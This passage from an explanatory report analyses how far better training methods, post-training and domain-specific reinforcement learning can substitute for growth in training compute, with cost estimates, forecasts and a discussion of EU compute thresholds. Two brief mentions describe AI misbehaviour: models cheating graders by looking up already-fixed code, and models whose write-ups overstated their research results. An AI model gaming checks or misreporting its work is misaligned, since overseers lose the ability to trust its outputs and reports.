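Byrnes, who is not a specialist in training language models, revised the post after readers objected, raising the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5 times to 10 times. One reader pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues tested only about six innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others, one of which might double efficiency by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these fell outside the period the paper covers. Another reader noted that experiments on very small models could miss improvements that matter only at scale. This is a fair criticism of a low estimate that relies on such experiments.

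### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Most of these estimates leave out post-training, the stages after pretraining. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pretraining, Gundlach and colleagues' analysis ends in 2023, and Mertens and colleagues exclude reasoning models. Yet reinforcement learning and other post-training methods produced many of the largest gains after 2024, and GPT-5 is the best-known example.

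Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, each earlier generation had been about a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

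According to Epoch AI, OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for the training that follows it, called post-training. Reasoning methods then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training could match spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the old kind. OpenAI used these methods on a smaller model, GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding and search.

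OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimates for closed models are rough even when a company has hinted at the cost. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still thinks it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built GPT-5 on the older GPT-4o.

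The comparison covers only the final training runs. The Information, a technology news site, projected that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that GPT-5, despite its smaller final run, probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

GPT-4.5 also doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates the normal return on pretraining compute from eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute and scored about as well as that trend predicts, or better. Its problem was that competitors had found cheaper ways to get the same abilities. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI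 probably considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that new methods can replace roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at least for reasoning and coding, but weaker evidence that they can do so repeatedly. Post-training can grow without adding much to total training compute only while it is a small share of that total, and Epoch AI expected this to last little more than a year. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, which is consistent with the record estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

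## Whether domain training could replace growth in compute

To replace growth in compute altogether, developers would need gains as large as GPT-5's every year, in many fields besides reasoning and coding, as the argument's fifth premise requires. They can probably afford the data for many more fields. But training on that data also takes compute, and if training compute stopped growing, AI would probably improve at less than half its recent pace.

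### What a new domain needs

To extend reinforcement learning to a new field, a developer needs tasks and usually a simulated workplace, which the industry calls an environment. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers how they build tasks and environments. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores each attempt. An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and whatever those actions affect, such as files or a copy of a website.

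For office work, the environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program. One task would be to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. For finance, a supplier might copy the Bloomberg terminal, a data service for traders, and ask the model for the five-year growth rates of a list of companies.

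The tasks have to suit the model's current ability, because it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 to 3 percent of its attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. Developers therefore need tasks at many levels of difficulty in a field and have to keep adding harder ones. Cursor's Composer 2.5, for example, needed 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the model before it.

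Graders also have to resist cheating. In some software tasks, for example, a model can look up a later version of the code in which a person has fixed the bug. Suppliers need many rounds of testing to find and fix such loopholes. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work is hard, though finding them isn't especially hard. Suppliers also have to make sure that contractors don't use a language model to do the work.

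When nobody can build a reliable grader, a developer can pay experts to demonstrate the work, then fine-tune the model on their examples. This also helps when the model almost never succeeds at the task by itself.

### What the data costs

SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, costs around $300,000. Single tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000. A developer that wants exclusive use of an environment or task pays four to five times as much.

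The compute used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, which sells such tasks, values each attempt at what the same computation would earn from customers. At the price of xAI's Grok 4, an attempt of 100,000 tokens is worth $1.50. If attempts become five times as long, as Mechanize expects within a year, each will be worth $7.50, and 320 attempts at a task will come to $2,400. Barber and Denain also cite this figure per task from Mechanize. Mechanize benefits from a high figure because it makes expensive tasks look like a small part of the total cost. The estimate also uses retail prices, which include the seller's margin.

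These prices allow a rough estimate for the whole economy. The US Department of Labor divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 kinds of task. With 100 training tasks for each kind, a developer would need about 1.9 million training tasks, which would cost between $0.4 billion and $3.8 billion. The compute to train on them would cost another $4.5 billion. With 1,000 for each kind, the tasks would cost $4 billion to $38 billion and the compute $45 billion. Much of this work is physical, and training on copies of websites can't teach a model physical tasks such as fitting a roof. Still, the sums are within reach of a company like OpenAI, which has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. But covering more fields in this way would itself use a lot of compute.

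Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched the questions in 29 benchmarks of realistic work to the Department of Labor's list of 18,797 kinds of task. Only 924 of them, about 5 percent, had at least five matching questions. Mercor sells expert data, so it has an interest in finding gaps. It also left out benchmarks that models have already mastered, which lowers the figure. Benchmarks need much the same ingredients as training data, so the map gives a rough idea of where those ingredients exist.

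The benchmarks have better coverage of occupations with a larger total wage bill. They include many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks. Good tasks and graders cost about as much to build for a small occupation as for a large one, but the market for the resulting ability is much smaller. Developers could therefore leave many fields uncovered even if domain training would work there.

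### Spending on data and on compute

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on training data. *Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, cites a rough estimate by investors and industry insiders that spending exceeded $10 billion that year, most of it from about five companies. *A Stargate for Data*, an essay by willdepue, puts payments to data vendors at about $7 billion a year and predicts that developers will spend over $100 billion a year by 2030. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, by Weinberg and Hornstein, reports that Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from makers of AI models.

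Compute costs more than training environments. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025. Environments would have cost about a quarter as much as compute, though Anthropic also pays for other kinds of data.

Data appears to be a substantial expense in training frontier models, but not yet the main one. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by ddkang, estimates that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024, but counts only the compute used to train the released models. Denain and Wu report that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute that year. If that share was typical, labelling cost about a third as much as all research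 and training compute.

### How much data each skill takes

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, doubts that domain training can stay cheap as developers extend it. His June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* is about sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent. Patel sees little clear progress on this in recent years and thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data.

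A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model also learns far more facts and languages than any person. Patel's evidence about single skills is more convincing. Teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and grading rules for work as specific as converting old documents into polished Word files. An educated person can learn a new programming language with far fewer teachers.

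Some people reply that evolution gave humans the equivalent of pretraining. Patel points out that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, little of which codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome is too small to store that much learned knowledge, but it could contain a very good method of learning.

Larger models learn more from each token, but the Chinchilla formula suggests a limit to how much data this can save, because its data term doesn't shrink as the model grows. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, even an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, about a seventh of the 1.4 trillion that Chinchilla used. Patel makes the same calculation with the original constants and gets about a tenth.

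Patel also argues that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months because distillation lets followers copy data but not training tricks. This is weaker evidence, since followers also learn methods from published papers. A later experiment from the Dwarkesh Podcast supports his view more directly, because newer text improved small models more than newer training recipes did.

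Patel accepts that domain training works but rejects the second premise, that it costs little in total. The fifth premise still holds in part, because a company can afford very inefficient training for a common task if it pays once and then sells the ability in billions of sessions. That doesn't help with work where unfamiliar problems come up every day. Patel includes software engineering in this category and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

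### Whether better learning methods would remove the problem

Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of compute-equivalent gains, agrees that today's models need a great deal of data but doesn't expect this to last. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sets out his view that if AI systems became good enough at AI research to speed it up dramatically, they would look for a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. With such a method, developers wouldn't need millions of examples for every job, so progress wouldn't depend on repeating current domain training in each field.

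One objection is that a method developed on computer tasks might fail in ordinary jobs. Davidson replies that learning methods transfer well between fields, even though trained models transfer poorly. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the learning method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero produced networks that mastered each game. Researchers designed the Transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images and sound.

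The new method would still need some examples of each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 330 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share these records, since the data may give them an advantage over competitors. Davidson expects many to agree if only they can use the resulting model, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the research boom.

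Davidson expects data problems to slow the boom, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes. Models learned today's techniques from millions of explanations and programs written by people, and nothing comparable would exist for techniques that AI had just invented. Developers also use human experts to improve their data, which would stop working once models were better than the experts.

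The argument is strongest against the assumption that future systems must learn as inefficiently as current ones. It is weakest at its first step, the automation of AI research. Davidson accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay this step, because little material shows good research judgment and skills from reinforcement learning still transfer poorly. A developer might then have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job, the kind of work Patel describes.

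In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested a small part of that job by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. A test built around one method can't show how soon AI will make such discoveries, but it suggests that forecasters shouldn't yet count on AI to solve sample efficiency.

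### How long compute can keep growing

Domain training needs to replace growth in training compute only if that growth slows. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and this growth may already be slowing, though the estimates are rough. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶. That is a 47-fold increase in three and a half years, or about threefold a year.

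Spending is growing at a similar rate. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it was a year earlier. Both figures include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how fast training runs are growing.

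Forecasters who expect a slowdown around 2028 to 2030 mainly cite cost and the time it takes to build chip factories. If OpenAI's spending tripled three more times, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI notes that the whole industry's capital spending on AI is only now approaching $1 trillion a year, and that producing compute much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

A rough calculation also points to about 2030. Epoch AI reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training run grew fivefold each year, its share of that capacity would nearly double annually. This could continue for a while because frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute and have spent only about a tenth of their research and training budgets on final runs. If they doubled their share of the world's compute and used half of those budgets for final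 runs, the largest run could take up ten times its present share, enough for about three and a half years of fivefold growth. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as capacity.

Rising revenue could postpone the limit. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also intends to set up its own data centres. If income keeps rising at this rate, developers could pay for larger runs than today's budgets suggest, although they would still have to wait for chips and power.

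### A simple forecast

Forecasters often combine compute and better methods in one formula:

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in efficiency

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists estimates of efficiency growth from about three to four times a year, so threefold is near the low end.

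The table compares this with slower growth and with a freeze, in which the largest training runs stay at their current size. The last column assumes that ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in Ho and colleagues' capability formula, so each entry is log(growth) / log(15).

| Case | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
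| Continued growth | 5× | 3× | 15× | 100% |
| Training grows only as fast as capacity | 2.6× | 3× | 7.8× | 76% |
| Freeze, efficiency growth unchanged | 1× | 3× | 3× | 41% |
| Freeze, efficiency grows half as fast | 1× | 1.73× | 1.73× | 20% |
| Freeze, low case with better data | 1× | 1.26× | 1.26× | 9% |
| Freeze, low case | 1× | 1.09× | 1.09× | 3% |

The third row is probably too optimistic. Developers measured the threefold gain while their training runs were growing, and part of it came from methods that work better in larger runs, so a freeze in training compute would end that part. Davidson suggests that efficiency might grow half as fast with constant training compute, as the fourth row assumes, and accepts that this slowdown could very plausibly prevent the research boom. Forethought's report treats the slowdown as a shortage of compute rather than data, so the claim in its title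 doesn't cover it.

The low case assumes that nobody finds another improvement like the Transformer, whose benefit grows with scale. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a 352-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 to the Transformer, a 3.7-fold gain to better balance between model size and data, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. Over eleven years, a 2.6-fold gain is about 9 percent a year (2.6^(1/11) ≈ 1.09), which matches the rate in the low case.

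The rate of 1.09 times a year is still too low to use as a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues left out gains from better data and from better ways of splitting text into tokens because their estimates of both were so uncertain. They put the first at up to 3 times and the second at 1.68 times. Including both in full raises the total gain from 2.6 times to about 13 times (2.6 × 1.68 × 3), or 1.26 times a year. Their study also covers only the period before reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated that training models to reason improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute. At 1.09 times a year, a gain of that size would take about 27 years.

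If compute stopped growing, progress would therefore probably continue at between a tenth and two-fifths of its recent pace. Even this wide range is uncertain, because Epoch AI warns that relaxing some common assumptions can change estimates of efficiency growth by close to a factor of ten. A freeze could also make it harder to find new methods whose benefits depend on scale, because some of them look unimpressive in small experiments. But developers could still run very large experiments with today's level of compute.

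### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a single number for efficiency, but domain training doesn't improve every ability equally. Suppose it gave a gain worth ten times the compute on the 5 percent of work tasks that Mercor found benchmarks for, and no gain on the rest. Measured on those benchmarks, the gain would be tenfold, but its geometric mean over all tasks would be 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12, or 12 percent.

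To match one year of fivefold growth in compute, a developer would need a fivefold gain in every field, or a 25-fold gain in half of them and none in the rest. Large gains in mathematics and programming alone can't meet that requirement, especially since fields with little pretraining text benefit least from training in other fields.

An unweighted average can also understate a narrow gain, because some fields matter more than others. A model that was much better at AI research and nothing else could help developers improve every other ability. Davidson's scenario therefore requires success in only one domain at first, and forecasts of it depend heavily on whether AI can invent better training methods.

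### Rules based on training compute

Governments use training compute to decide which models need closer attention, partly because developers can estimate it before training begins. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Domain training complicates such rules because it can change a model's capabilities while adding little compute.

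Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties for its modification, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor would meet this condition with Composer 2.5, because the further training used 5.7 times as much compute as the base model's training. The total of about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is also well above the threshold for systemic risk, though the base model alone, at about 5.9 × 10²⁴, was below it.

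Thomson Reuters would fall below the one-third threshold, because its legal training added at most about 12 percent to the model's training compute. A company that repeated DeepSeek's R1-Zero run on someone else's base model would also fall below it. That run used under 4 percent of the compute used for pretraining, yet it greatly improved the model's mathematics. The rule can therefore miss low-compute modifications that matter more than the high-compute ones it covers.

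A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match a model at a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold three years later with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.09 a year, the developer would still need about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators deciding how often to revise a threshold face the same uncertainty about efficiency as forecasters.

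Compute thresholds remain useful for identifying the strongest general models, which still require very large training runs and serve as the base for many specialized models. They are a poor way to detect a single dangerous ability, such as writing software attacks, because a developer could add it to a smaller model with targeted training. To detect such an ability, regulators would have to test the modified model, even if the modification took little compute.
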